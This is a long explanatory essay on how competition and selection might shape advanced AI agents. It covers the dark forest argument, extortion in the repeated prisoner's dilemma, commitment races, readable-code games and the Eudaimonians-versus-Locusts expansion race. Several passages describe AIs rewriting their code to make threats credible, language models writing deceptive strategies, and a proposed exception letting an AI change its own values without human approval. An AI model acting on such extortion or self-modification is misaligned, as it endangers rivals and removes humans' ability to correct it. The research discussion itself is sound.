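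The reply also predicts that advanced agents will be less warlike than people, because human aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards kin came from natural selection, and minds that copy themselves as software should lose them. But the security dilemma requires only fear and uncertainty, not these drives. The prediction is also in some tension with a later passage about two AIs, one that wants only to build spaceships and one that wants only paperclips. The reply predicts that the spaceship-builder would win any realistic conflict and fill the universe with its values. If competition can still determine which goals survive, it can presumably also determine how the surviving agents treat their rivals.

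A better objection concerns distance. Messages take minutes or hours within the solar system and years or decades to reach nearby stars, which the reply compares to the delays in ancient empires. Delays reach thousands of years or more only if settlement spans the galaxy or beyond. Minds and cultures would probably also diverge on Earth, where enemies are much easier to reach. Interstellar distances make invasion impractical as well as government. Torres's conclusion therefore depends on whether destroying a distant civilisation is much easier than conquering it, and on whether the attacker can stay anonymous.

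### The dark forest

According to the "dark forest" argument, the safest course for a civilisation is to hide, and to destroy any other civilisation it discovers. The name comes from a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin, in which the universe resembles a forest full of silent hunters. Every civilisation wants to survive, and because resources are finite, civilisations that keep growing will eventually compete. When two of them discover each other, neither can be sure that the other is peaceful, or that the other believes it to be peaceful. Messages take years to arrive, and in that time a harmless neighbour could develop dangerous technology.

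The economist Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, lists a dark forest among the possible threats from AI because he thinks any alien civilisation would most probably consist of AIs. He suggests that economists study how a planet could deter others from striking and when it should try to cooperate instead.

Whether a strike is really the safest course depends on several probabilities. Let $q$ be the chance that the neighbour will eventually destroy you if you leave it alone. Let $s$ be the chance that your strike succeeds, and suppose that a failed strike leads to certain destruction in return. Even a successful one may reveal your position to a third party, which then destroys you with probability $d$. Striking is safer than waiting only if

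$$s(1-d) > 1-q.$$

If strikes succeed 99% of the time and third parties respond to 5% of them, an agent that attacks a neighbour has about a 94% chance of surviving. Attacking would then be a mistake if the neighbour's own chance of attacking was less than about 6%, so the mere possibility that a neighbour is hostile would not be enough to justify a strike.

Striking first also requires a target that can be eliminated. Suppose a neighbour has 100 separate settlements and each attack has a 99% chance of destroying one. The chance of destroying them all is only about 37%, and any survivors would know they had an enemy. First strikes are therefore much more attractive against a civilisation on one planet than against one that has spread out.

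The argument that competition favours aggression would be weaker if peaceful agents could prove their intentions. Two AIs in the same building might let each other inspect their software. Over interstellar distances, an AI could send a copy of its code, but the recipient would have no easy way to check that the sender ran it.

If the dark forest argument is correct, attacking rivals and expanding quickly may be competing strategies. A fast-growing civilisation is easier to see, so it attracts attacks while it is still small enough to destroy. The survivors might be inconspicuous civilisations that grow slowly and rarely attack, unlike those in Hanson's race to the frontier.

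### Cheating and extortion in repeated games

Most dealings between advanced agents would probably involve less force than this. They might trade, share research or divide up territory, and either side could gain by breaking its word. The standard model of such dealings is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

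Repeated interaction can make cooperation the better strategy. Suppose that after each round there is a probability $\delta$ that the players will meet again, and that your partner will never cooperate again once you have cheated. Keeping your word is worth 3 in each round, for an expected total of $3/(1-\delta)$. Cheating is worth 5 once and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of $5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Keeping your word is therefore at least as good as cheating if $\delta$ is at least a half. The threat of retaliation does not deter a first strike that destroys the partner, because nobody is left to retaliate.

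The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments in which programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move, won both. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* lists the qualities Axelrod saw in successful programs. They never defected first, they punished defection, they forgave opponents that went back to cooperating, and their behaviour was easy to understand. However, tit-for-tat copes badly with mistakes, because a single accidental defection can start a long series of reprisals.

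For decades, few people suspected that a player could do better by blackmail. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that force any opponent to accept an unfair split. The extortioner needs to remember only the previous round. She cooperates with a fixed probability after each of its four possible outcomes, and she can choose these probabilities so that the long-run average scores satisfy

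$$s_X - 1 = \chi\,(s_Y - 1),$$

where $s_X$ is her score, $s_Y$ is her opponent's and $\chi$ is the extortion factor. The 1 is what each gets from mutual defection, so she always gains $\chi$ times as much above that level as he does.

For a factor of 3, she can cooperate with probability 11/13 after both cooperated, 1/2 after only he defected, 7/26 after only she defected, and never after both defected. Her opponent can't alter the ratio, however clever he is or however much he remembers. If he always defects, they each get 1 point per round. He does best by always cooperating, which gives him about 1.91 and her about 3.73. Press and Dyson simulated opponents who kept making small changes that raised their own scores, and all of them ended up cooperating fully with the extortioner. An opponent who understands her strategy could refuse to cooperate until she offers better terms, but this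 helps only if she can still change her strategy.

An extortioner never scores less than its opponent, but extortion may still fail to spread. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) pits a related strategy, which holds every opponent to exactly 2 points, against Pavlov, which repeats its last move if that went well and switches if it went badly. The coercive strategy wins every match against Pavlov, by about 2.45 to 2. But two Pavlov players get 3 points each, while two coercive players get 2. If half the population plays each strategy, coercive players average 2.23 and Pavlov players 2.5. Pavlov also scores higher in every other mixture, and eventually drives the coercive strategy extinct.

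Extortioners treat each other even worse, and end up with 1 point each. They do better among agents that always cooperate, where the contest resembles the hawk–dove game. With an extortion factor of 3, extortioners would settle at about 44% of such a population, and everyone would average 2.5 points instead of the 3 they would get if all cooperated. This mixture is fragile, because a player who always defects would average about 3.2 in it.

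*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) found that generous strategies win in the long run. A generous player always cooperates with someone who does the same. If cooperation breaks down, both players get less than they could have had, and the generous player accepts the larger loss. In simulations of 1,000 populations of 100 players, every population began with extortionate strategies, and the average strategy moved steadily towards generosity. When players could use any strategy based only on the previous round, populations spent over 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as they would have by chance.

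Generosity has a limit, though. When selection is weak, a generous strategy in a population of $N$ players can resist all others only if its opponent bears at least

$$\frac{N+1}{2N-1}$$

as large a loss as the generous player does. This is about 51% for 100 players and 58% for 10. A player who lets cheats off more lightly than that is open to exploitation. For two players the figure is 100%, which leaves no room for generosity at all.

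These results may depend on which strategies take part. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that did well in all of them (*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, 2024).

### When extortion pays

Extortion can succeed in very small populations. If only two players are competing, each gets ahead by making the other worse off, even if it loses something itself. In a large population, a player who spoils one relationship falls behind all the pairs who cooperate. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) calculates that Pavlov scores better than an extortioner in direct competition once the population is larger than $1+\chi$, which is four players for an extortion factor of 3. When all strategies with a one-round memory were allowed, extortion did well only in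 populations of about ten or fewer. In larger ones it mainly helped to break up groups of constant defectors, after which cooperative strategies could take over. Extortion would therefore do poorly in a world with billions of independent agents, but might do better in one with a handful of great powers.

Extortion can also succeed if extortioners recognise their own kind and treat each other well. Adami and Hintze gave their coercive players a tag that let them cooperate with each other and coerce everyone else. These players could displace players who always defected if they started with more than 20% of the population. If the defectors also learned to recognise and cooperate with each other, the coercive players had to start with more than 69%. Adami and Hintze expect any such advantage to be short-lived, because victims can imitate the tag.

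Outsiders might take longer to imitate a group's recognition signal if its members are software. An AI could prove its membership with a secret cryptographic key, which outsiders would have to steal first. Recognition can also serve purposes other than extortion. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, used simulated evolution to train strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some strategies evolved a "handshake", a pattern of moves by which they recognise each other, and used it to keep invaders out. The strategies best at invading other populations were those trained to maximise their total payoff.

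A third possibility is that extortioners and victims belong to separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes that live inside it. Extortioners then never play against each other. Hilbe and colleagues found that neither side could extort the other if both evolved at the same speed. If the microbes evolved faster, they gained at first by adjusting quickly to their hosts. In the long run, though, the hosts came to extort the microbes and took more than 90% of the surplus on average, because the microbes adapted to the hosts' demands before the hosts adapted to the microbes.

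In *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), human volunteers played against computer programs, some extortionate and some generous. The extortionate programs scored significantly higher, and half of them got more than they would have from mutual cooperation. The volunteers cooperated with them as often as with the generous programs, and cooperated more as the game went on. The programs never played against copies of themselves and, unlike the volunteers, never changed strategy.

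## Whether competition favours rigid strategies

The extortionate programs in that experiment may have done well because nothing the volunteers did could change them. Selection might therefore reward agents simply for being rigid. An agent can be rigid in one way and flexible in others. An AI with *fixed goals* might want to calculate pi forever, whatever anyone tells it, but still change its plans every hour. An AI with a *binding commitment* has made itself unable to give way on some point, such as a border, even if it later wants to. An agent with *fixed behaviour* does the same thing in all conditions because it never learns.

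### The advantage of being unable to back down

Suppose two agents want the same star, which is worth 10, and a fight costs the loser 40. One has rewritten its code so that it will fight whatever happens, and the other knows this. The other would average −15 by fighting and get 0 by retreating, so it retreats and the committed agent gets 10. If both have rewritten their code, neither can retreat, and they average −15 each. As long as uncommitted agents share stars with one another, these are the payoffs of the hawk-dove game, and under selection alone committed agents would settle at a quarter of the population.

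Unlike an animal born a hawk, an AI could choose when to commit to a strategy. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, the AI researcher Kokotajlo (2019) worries about agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resistance would be worse, and makes threats whenever it expects its victim to give in. Two such agents would each want to commit first, as in the game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

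Which agent moves first depends here on how much each knows about the other when it commits. An agent that works out what its rival will do and adapts to it has in effect let the rival go first, even if the rival acts years later. Thinking carefully about a rival can therefore be a disadvantage, and agents have a reason to commit while they still know very little.

Agents that commit early could make incompatible commitments. *The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of two AIs that bind themselves early on to punish bullies, but define bullying differently. One objects to any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could get. If they bargain over 30 stars, and one AI can use all 30 but the other only 15, Nash's solution gives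 them 15 each, whereas the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them 20 and 10. If the AI that can use all 30 follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and insists on 20, while the other follows Nash and insists on 15, their demands total 35 stars and they would go to war.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who saw this coming might commit too early, because each gains by committing sooner, although all would benefit from waiting until they knew more. He also doubts that the rarity of such disasters among humans is much comfort, because humans find it hard to bind themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She couldn't have carried out the threat, but an AI might be able to make itself follow through by altering its code. He holds these claims only weakly. They apply to agents that ignore the past, and an agent that expects to meet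 bullies has a reason to stop ignoring it.

### Conditional commitments and readable code

A commitment can also depend on what the other side has committed to. According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), Thomas Schelling was already writing about commitment to a "conditional choice" in 1956, and in 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz applied a similar idea to computer programs that can read each other. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe a very simple program of this kind. It cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. In the prisoner's dilemma from the last section, two copies of this program get 3 points each, while a player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1. Cooperation is then stable even in a single round. The program is completely rigid,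 yet it makes peace possible. (It is also fussy, since it would treat a copy with one extra space as an enemy.)

Readable code doesn't end the race, however. DiGiovanni and colleagues imagine two AI assistants arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and a third is worth 1 to both. If the assistants choose different slots, nobody gets anything. One possible program always insists on its owner's favourite slot. Another also insists on its owner's favourite, but gives way to a rival that always insists. If these are the only two programs in use, always insisting is better when there is more than a one-in-four chance that the other side has sent the program that gives way. Both sides may believe the chance is that high and send programs that always insist, which can read each other's code but don't use what they read.

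Delays can cause the same problem. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Over interstellar distances, that delay would be at least several years.

Code may also be less readable in practice. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that agents may be unable to inspect all of a program, and that its owner might change it after the inspection. Transparent programs can also be deceptive. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models wrote programs for such games, and some of the strategies that emerged were cooperative and others deceptive. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments, such as a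 promise never to use a certain move, that others can check by watching what an agent does, without access to its code. These commitments should help in trade, though not against a successful first strike.

### Making a clash less harmful

If agents can't avoid incompatible demands, they might still reduce the damage. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done. In the meeting example, each assistant could keep its program but add a renegotiation clause that switches both to the third slot if their demands clash and both have the clause. Each side then gets 1 instead of nothing, which is as much as it would have got by giving in. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players would want to guarantee themselves at least this much, provided they don't expect others to punish them for being willing to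 renegotiate.

Agreeing on such an arrangement is easier than agreeing on who should win. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version of Chicken in which each driver gets −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 3 on average, so if both are confident of getting 5, they will refuse.

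Instead, the drivers can agree to write down their moves in a "token" round and commit in advance to act on the result. In the example, they also need to be able to pay each other, and one of them needs an extra option that gives the other 8. They can then replace every payoff $v$ by $0.5v + 2.5$. Each driver loses 2 instead of 9 in a clash, because it leads to a real crash only about 42% of the time. A driver who swerves alone gets 3 instead of 1, and the winner still gets 5. The same tactics make sense in the new game as in the old one, so the drivers can accept it even if they disagree about who will win.

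DiGiovanni's agenda includes a more dramatic version, in which the two sides simulate a war and honour its result. In the contested star example, two committed agents would then average 5 against each other instead of −15, and would still get 10 against anyone who backs down. Selection would therefore spread commitment through the whole population, but this would do no harm, because everyone would average 5, as in a population of doves.

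The safety net may also tempt agents to demand more than they would without it. DiGiovanni responds that an agent should take part only if the other side would make the same demands whether or not it did. Checking this requires knowing what the other side would have demanded in a situation that never happened, which is much harder than reading its actual demand.

### Refusing to reward threats

Another reply to commitment races is to make bullying unprofitable. Suppose two agents must agree how to divide 10 points or get nothing. If one thinks 5 each is fair but faces a demand for 6, it can accept with a probability just under 5/6, so that the demand earns slightly less than 5 on average. For a demand of 9, the probability would be just under 5/9. Small disagreements about fairness then don't make conflict certain. In the dispute over 30 stars, an AI that considers 15 a fair share for its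 rival would accept a demand for 20 nearly three quarters of the time.

Greedy agents that always demand 6 can't spread among agents that refuse in this way. They earn slightly less than 5 from the refusers and nothing from each other, while refusers earn 5 from each other and about 3.3 from the greedy. But agents that always accept do better than refusers because they get 4 from the greedy, so refusal has the same weakness as other kinds of punishment. Refusal also can't deter an agent that bound itself without considering how others would respond.

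*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, argues that there is no great hurry to commit, because an agent only has to do so before it looks at what its rival has done. Suppose both sides blindly commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a point for every point its own share falls below 51%. Both end up with 47%, so a small overlap between their demands causes only a small loss. Under the same rule, a large overlap causes a much larger loss. Both sides end up with 20% if each demands 60%, and with nothing if each demands two thirds.

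Its author soon found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could gain by making an exception and giving in to rivals that had committed themselves before they could know about the exception, because this would not encourage more rivals to commit. But if many agents make this exception, those that commit early and without thinking win after all. Nobody seems to have a general solution, though all these replies suggest that the most successful commitments would be rules for responding to others rather than fixed demands.

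### Specialists and generalists

A simpler advantage of fixed behaviour is that it requires no resources for learning. In a hypothetical world where half the seasons are good and half are bad, a specialist doubles its numbers in each good season and loses half of them in each bad one. A generalist grows by 10% every season. A learner recognises the season and behaves like whichever of the two does better in it, but the equipment this requires reduces its numbers by 5% each time.

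| | Good season | Bad season | After 20 mixed seasons | After 20 good seasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | ×2 | ×0.5 | ×1 | ×1,048,576 |
| Generalist | ×1.1 | ×1.1 | ×6.7 | ×6.7 |
| Learner | ×1.9 | ×1.045 | ×952 | ×375,900 |

In the mixed world, the specialist's population does not grow in the long run, even though its growth averages 25% per season, because each halving cancels a doubling. It overtakes the generalist only if more than about 57% of seasons are good. In constant conditions it outgrows all the other strategies, but after 20 good seasons it is still less than three times as numerous as the learner. Selection against an unnecessary ability to learn is therefore slow if the ability reduces growth only slightly.

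These figures assume that all specialists face the same season. If they were spread across many star systems with independent seasons, about half would do well at any time, and their total numbers would grow by 25% per season, or about 87-fold in 20 seasons. Space settlement could therefore protect fixed behaviour even in an unpredictable universe, although learners would still do better.

Hanson's frontier model holds technology fixed, so a colony could copy the best possible seed and never redesign it. But a colony's environment also includes its rivals, and they can change even if the laws of physics can't. Hutter compares tic-tac-toe with chess. A player can completely learn the optimal strategy for tic-tac-toe, after which more intelligence is of no use. Chess also has an optimal strategy, but no feasible computer could find it by searching to the end of every game, so players can always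 improve. Colonies may eventually learn the best way to build seeds, as players can with tic-tac-toe, but still have room to improve at dealing with rivals, as in chess.

Hutter expects selection to favour adaptability. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The chess computer Deep Blue does badly by this standard because it can only play chess. He thinks competition would push virtual agents towards AIXI, a mathematical ideal of the most intelligent possible agent, which no real computer can fully match. Near that limit, even a tiny difference in intelligence might decide which agents survive.

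Experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma give some support to adaptability. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) entered language models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies. The models matched or outperformed the best of these, and noticed within a few rounds when an opponent changed its strategy. Still, tit-for-tat was among the best classical strategies, so a short, fixed rule can also do well if it tells the agent to respond to what others do.

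### The price of loyal successors

Checking each redesigned successor for value drift, an unintended change in goals, slows a lineage's growth, but loyalty also has benefits. Copies that trust each other need fewer guards, contracts and courts, as in Shulman's superorganisms. Suppose that checking costs a lineage 2% of its growth per generation but that trust among its members adds 3%. Its relative fitness is then

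$$0.98 \times 1.03 \approx 1.009,$$

and it doubles in size relative to a careless lineage about every 74 generations. If trust adds only 1%, relative fitness is about 0.990, and the loyal lineage halves in relative size about every 68 generations. Selection therefore favours fixed goals when loyalty improves growth by more than the checks reduce it.

The benefit probably depends on how closely the copies work together. In a crowded data centre, a disloyal copy could steal from its neighbours or sabotage a shared project. On Hanson's frontier, a colony launches its seeds towards stars a hundred light-years away and may never hear from them again. The seeds' loyalty does nothing for the colony's growth, so selection there does little to preserve any goals except those that keep the lineage moving. In settled regions behind the frontier, neighbours can cooperate for a long time, so loyalty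 may help them grow and selection may preserve it.

Fixed goals also protect a lineage from rivals that try to persuade its members to join them. If two lineages are otherwise equal, but one loses 1% of its members to the other each generation, its size relative to the other falls by about 2% each time. But an agent that can't be persuaded will also reject good arguments, including some that would help it grow.

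Sometimes an agent could even protect what it cares about by changing its goals. One safe Pareto improvement uses a *surrogate goal*. An AI makes its successor care about something unimportant slightly more than it cares about its original concerns. Enemies would then threaten the unimportant thing instead. DiGiovanni gives an example of how strict rules could prevent this. Developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AIs then kills all the humans. Nobody is left to approve a surrogate goal, so the AI's original values remain exposed to threats. He suggests an exception for cases where the AI wants to adopt a surrogate goal and can't reach any humans.

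### Whether selection ends in uniformity

A more radical argument holds that unlimited selection would leave only one kind of agent, with no individuality at all. It treats an agent as a policy, $\pi$, which is a complete rule for what to do in any situation. If $S(\pi)$ measures how well a policy does under selection, the share of agents that follow it is

$$p(\pi) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{\beta S(\pi)},$$

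where $\beta$ is the strength of selection and $Z$ makes the shares add up to one. As $\beta$ grows without limit, every policy except the best disappears. If two policies score 1.00 and 0.99, the better one is 2.7 times as common when $\beta$ is 100, and about 22,000 times as common when $\beta$ is 1,000.

This is the odds rule in another form, for types that start out equally common. $S$ corresponds to the logarithm of a type's growth per generation, and $\beta$ to the number of generations. "Unlimited" selection therefore means endless generations with constant relative fitness. Over finitely many generations, small differences hardly matter. Over 1,000 generations, an advantage of 0.1% multiplies the odds by only about 2.7, and an advantage of 0.001% by about 1.01. A lineage that crosses the galaxy in 1,000 hops could therefore keep many harmless habits.

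Some traits, such as the names an AI gives its files, would survive even endless selection because they have no effect on growth. Others affect growth so little that a small amount of slack would preserve them. Near the best policy, changing a trait by a distance $d$ reduces growth by roughly $\tfrac12\lambda d^2$, where $\lambda$ measures how sharply growth falls as the trait changes. If selection tolerates a loss of $\epsilon$, the trait can vary by up to $\sqrt{2\epsilon/\lambda}$ in either direction. If one trait's $\lambda$ is 10,000 times smaller than another's, it can therefore vary 100 times as much.

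There may also be no single best policy. A design ideal for mining comets could be poor at running a court, so different designs might win in different niches. Hutter expects easy copying and experimentation to make virtual life much more diverse at first, with specially designed minds filling economic niches. But a sufficiently capable agent could make its own specialists for every niche, much as one human body contains both liver cells and neurons. The economy would then contain many kinds of worker that all serve one set of goals. This works only if the agent can control its specialists and independent minds wouldn't do the same jobs better.

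The formula also assumes that a policy's score doesn't depend on what everyone else is doing. In the hawk–dove game it does, and the two types do equally well when a quarter of the population are hawks. Stronger selection would return the population to that mixture faster after a disturbance, without removing either type. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper includes a game like rock, paper, scissors, in which Hawk beats Dove, Dove beats Crazy and Crazy beats Hawk, so no pure strategy is best against all the others. A population could still become uniform if every agent chose its moves at random in the right proportions, so games like these allow diversity without guaranteeing it.

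Intelligence uses computing power that could have gone into growth, so selection will oppose extra thinking once it brings in fewer resources than it uses. That point may differ between niches. If greater intelligence instead used almost no resources and helped against every opponent, the most intelligent type might win whatever the others did.

Even agents with the same policy need not behave alike, because a policy determines how an agent responds to its own history. If one copy of an upload spent a century trading and another spent it alone on a comet, they would end up with different skills, friends and memories. Hutter gives the extreme example of an AIXI, which he thinks would probably kill itself if its upbringing had taught it to expect heaven, but not if the same program had been taught to expect hell.

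## Whether agents with other goals can keep up with pure expanders

If an agent's final goals had no effect on its growth, even endless selection would not favour or eliminate them. The hardest rival to match is a *locust*, an agent or civilisation that values only expansion and will use up any resource to expand faster. A civilisation that wants something else, such as music or paperclips, can try to behave exactly like a locust until the competition is over.

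### Copying a rival's strategy

The term "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts the player who makes it. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if she had gone second. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so there is no such strategy.

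In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), Christiano applies a looser version to AI. He supposes that for any strategy an AI with the wrong goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous one that should gain them about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence that is useful for many goals. Suppose a hostile AI holds 1% of all resources, and humans and their loyal AIs hold the other 99%. The humans and their AIs can split into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the hostile AI, and each group can do what it does. Together, they can then expect to keep 99% of the resources.

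Wei Dai objects that this works only if one side's gain is the other's loss, which is rarely true of wars or technological races. In his example, side A values its own victory at 3, side B's victory at 2, and the ruin of both at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first, and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of victory and otherwise ruins both. If A passes, B has the same options, and if both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

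B would press the button, since 60% of 3 is more than half of 3. A can therefore expect 1.8 from pressing, 1.2 from passing and 2 from surrendering, so it surrenders. If A placed no value on B's victory, it would press the button and win 60% of the time. A loses because it would rather see B win than risk ruin, and it can't copy B's recklessness without giving up that preference. Wei Dai thinks altruistic agents are at a similar disadvantage with threats to destroy everything, which a ruthless agent can make more credibly.

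He had also argued earlier, in the comments on Christiano's post, that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand, and that an AI that respects its users' mistakes should do worse than one that has no users. Christiano answers that users only need to want their AI to gather influence and remain under their control, because the AI can judge which resources are worth having as well as any rival can. But he worries that people will give their resources to a badly designed AI that seemed like a good idea at the time.

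### Eudaimonians against Locusts

Seven years before Christiano's post, Shulman made a similar argument about space settlement. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that begin to expand at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. If the Locusts were bound to capture nearly everything, there would be little anyone could do. But if the two split the universe evenly and wasted nothing, the outcome could be half as good as a universe that belonged entirely to the Eudaimonians.

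Shulman expects a nearly even split between the Eudaimonians and the Locusts. The Eudaimonians can expand at almost full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies, and turn to welfare afterwards. Until then, they only need to carry instructions for creating happy lives later. Any probe that can cross space, build factories and launch copies of itself already needs an AI, star maps and an enormous technical library, so these instructions might add one part in a billion to its data. Since data storage is a small part of the probe's mass, Shulman suggests that the extra load might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Meteorite impacts and uneven gaps between stars would make a bigger difference.

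The instructions could be shorter still, because a probe could simply carry an order to obey messages that follow behind the frontier. (It would need a reliable way to tell its own side's messages from the Locusts'.)

The figure of one part in a trillion covers only the instructions. Shulman accepts that the Eudaimonians must also do whatever else the Locusts do to gain speed, however wasteful. Locusts that had fallen behind the frontier might take whole solar systems apart for a one-in-ten-trillion chance that a rocket catches up. They might dismantle clusters of galaxies to build telescopes, then send the pioneers advice on how to travel a trillionth faster. The Eudaimonians would do the same as long as it increased the resources that eventually went to happy lives. But the opportunities shrink as the universe fills up and each new colony has fewer places left to send its descendants, so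 the Eudaimonians would have no reason to use up the last galaxies they settled.

Hanson commented that this could work if the Eudaimonians controlled a large part of the frontier at the start. They would have to compete as hard as everyone else and use each oasis only after it was too far behind the frontier to help it, which he thinks requires a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Another commenter doubted that anyone would fund happy lives without benefiting personally. Shulman thinks Locust probes would have more trouble finding supporters, because a launch requires mobilising huge resources and few people would be excited by mere replication.

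### When a speed penalty matters

Shulman doesn't work out how large a penalty the Eudaimonians could survive, so the arithmetic in this part is an addition to his argument. Suppose that space doesn't expand, and that both sides set out at the same moment from homes a distance $d$ apart. The slower side travels at a fraction $k$ of the faster side's speed. It reaches a place first only if that place is less than $k$ times as far from its own home as from its rival's. Those places fill a sphere of radius

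$$r = \frac{kd}{1-k^2}.$$

If the two sides' homes are 10 light years apart and one side expands 1% more slowly, the slower side arrives first only inside a sphere with a radius of about 500 light years.

The next table gives the result for smaller penalties at the same starting distance. It assumes travel near light speed and a reachable region that extends 15.4 billion light years in every direction. The delay is how far the slower side has fallen behind at the edge of that region.

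| Speed penalty | Radius of the slower side's sphere | Delay at the edge | Slower side's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 light years | 160 million years | almost nothing |
| 1 in 1 billion | 5 billion light years | 15 years | 3% |
| 1 in 2 billion | 10 billion light years | 8 years | 21% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 50 billion light years | 1.5 years | 44% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 5 trillion light years | 6 days | just under 50% |

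Shulman's penalty is therefore far too small to matter. The Eudaimonians begin to suffer serious losses only at a penalty of around one part in two billion, when the sphere becomes smaller than the reachable region.

These thresholds depend heavily on the starting distance. Two civilisations in galaxies 2 million light years apart could tolerate far larger penalties, since it would take one part in 10,000 to shrink the slower side's sphere to 10 billion light years. Rivals from the same solar system could tolerate much less. If their launch sites were one light-hour apart, a penalty of one part in a trillion would confine the slower side to a sphere of 57 million light years, less than a ten-millionth of the reachable volume. But the slower side could make up for that by launching a week earlier, so launch dates and luck would probably decide the outcome between rivals this close together.

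A late start can do much more harm than the instructions. If both sides travel at nearly the speed of light from homes 10 light years apart, and one of them launches $\tau$ years after the other, its share of the distant universe is about

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\tau}{10}\right).$$

Five extra years of thought before the launch would cut the Eudaimonians' share from 50% to 25%, and ten years would leave them with nothing. They therefore can't delay the launch to work out what happiness is, although they can postpone being happy without losing the race.

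### A limit to the race

If the supply of galaxies were endless, the faster side would eventually surround the slower one and keep expanding, even if it were only one part in a trillion faster. Cosmic expansion prevents this. More distant galaxies are moving away faster, and the expansion is accelerating, so even a traveller who left today at the speed of light would never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Sandberg puts this limit at 4.71 billion parsecs, about 15.4 billion light years.

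Expansion also takes away a coasting probe's speed relative to the galaxies around it. For the late universe, Sandberg approximates the distance it covers in time $t$ as

$$s(t) = \frac{v_0}{H}\left(1 - e^{-Ht}\right),$$

where $v_0$ is the launch speed and $H$ is the rate of expansion. However long it travels, the probe never gets farther than $v_0/H$.

Settlers can go farther if they stop to build fresh probes. At half the speed of light, a single launch reaches 1.24 billion parsecs. Stopping once every billion years increases this to 2.31 billion, which multiplies the volume within reach by about six and a half. Continuous acceleration would add only another 2%, so settlers would gain little reach by stopping more often.

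A slow civilisation with no rivals loses very little. If it maintains its speed by stopping regularly, a 1% speed penalty reduces the distance it can reach by 1% and the volume by about 3%. The same penalty is ruinous in the table only because a faster rival takes the rest.

### How much the race would burn

The Eudaimonians must match the Locusts' speed almost exactly, whatever speed the Locusts choose. The energy needed to launch a mass $m$ at speed $v$ is

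$$E = (\gamma - 1)mc^2, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}},$$

which grows without limit as $v$ approaches the speed of light, $c$. A probe that has to stop at its destination must also carry fuel for braking. Even with a perfect engine that turns matter entirely into light, the launch mass is then $e^{\tanh^{-1}(v/c)}$ times the mass that arrives. Together, the two formulas give the following figures.

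| Speed | Energy per kilogram delivered, in units of that kilogram's own mass-energy | Lag behind light over a billion light years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of light speed | 5.6 | 111 million years |
| 99% | 86 | 10 million years |
| 99.9% | 955 | 1 million years |
| 99.99% | 9,900 | 100,000 years |

After the first step, each extra nine needs about ten times as much energy and reduces the lag to a tenth.

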